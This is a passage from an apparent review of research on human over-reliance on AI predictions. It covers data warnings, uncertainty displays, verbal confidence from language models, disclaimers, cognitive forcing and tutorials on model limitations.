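Lukassen and colleagues propose showing a warning about unusual data separately from the narrative, and before it, so that fluent prose can't obscure the problem. They did not test this, but a simple check could have triggered the warning in their data. The household's weekly use had ranged from about 64 to 273 kWh, and in the abnormal cases the previous week's value was always within 5 kWh of either 51 or 328. A program that checked whether this value lay within the known range would have caught all 60 cases, while the better LLM judge caught 55% at most. Real problems are often less extreme, such as a gradual change in a family's habits, and a range check would miss many of them. Nobody has shown that readers would heed the warning.

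There is more evidence for showing uncertainty. Marusich and colleagues cite their own 2024 experiment, in which people made better decisions when they saw how uncertain a prediction was than when they saw only the prediction. In a separate 2021 experiment by some of the same researchers, adding explanations to predictions did not improve decisions. Unlike persuasive text, which supports every prediction equally, a probability varies with the case, so readers can use it to judge when to be careful.

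Language models can also express uncertainty in words. Steyvers and colleagues compared people's confidence in an answer with the probability that the language model had assigned to it. When people read ordinary explanations, their confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of about 0.6, compared with about 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' own probabilities. The probabilities contained useful information about likely errors that the explanations did not convey. The researchers then selected the trials in which the wording happened to match the probability, such as those where "I am not sure" accompanied a low probability. In those trials, people were better at recognizing right answers, and their estimates were closer to the truth.

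Their decisions did not improve, however. On multiple-choice questions, people gave the language model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, whereas the model was right on 39% of those questions. Most of them lacked the specialist knowledge to find a better answer, so knowing that the model might be wrong was of little use. It should be more useful to a doctor who can order another test or a teacher who can talk to the student, but the study didn't include such people.

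Plain warnings may help a little. Marusich and colleagues also describe an experiment by Bo and colleagues on logic questions from a law school admission test, in which a disclaimer that stayed on the screen tended to improve people's judgment of when to rely on a language model. Other measures reduced over-reliance but made people slower. The model's help raised accuracy by 10%, but when the researchers made its answers right only half the time, people with its help were 4% less accurate than the model alone. Guessing among the several options would have been even less accurate, so some reliance was sensible.

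Another approach, called *cognitive forcing*, is to make people think before they accept an answer. He and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which it reduced over-reliance. But in their own study, all participants had to make a decision before they saw the model's, and those with explanations still gave up most of their correct answers when the model disagreed. The chatbot that asked people to compare their own reasons with the model's did not do significantly better than the ordinary scripted one. People kept 26% of their correct answers with it and 23% with the scripted one.

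The chatbot's prompts may explain this. They asked about the user's reasons and then supplied more explanations of the model's prediction, but didn't ask what might make the prediction wrong. He and colleagues also mention work by Chiang and Yin, who reduced over-reliance with a short tutorial on a model's limitations. A description of an engineered feature could similarly include an example in which the feature misleads, such as a student whose clicks rise steadily because the course website keeps crashing. That example would give a teacher a specific reason to check before following the model.
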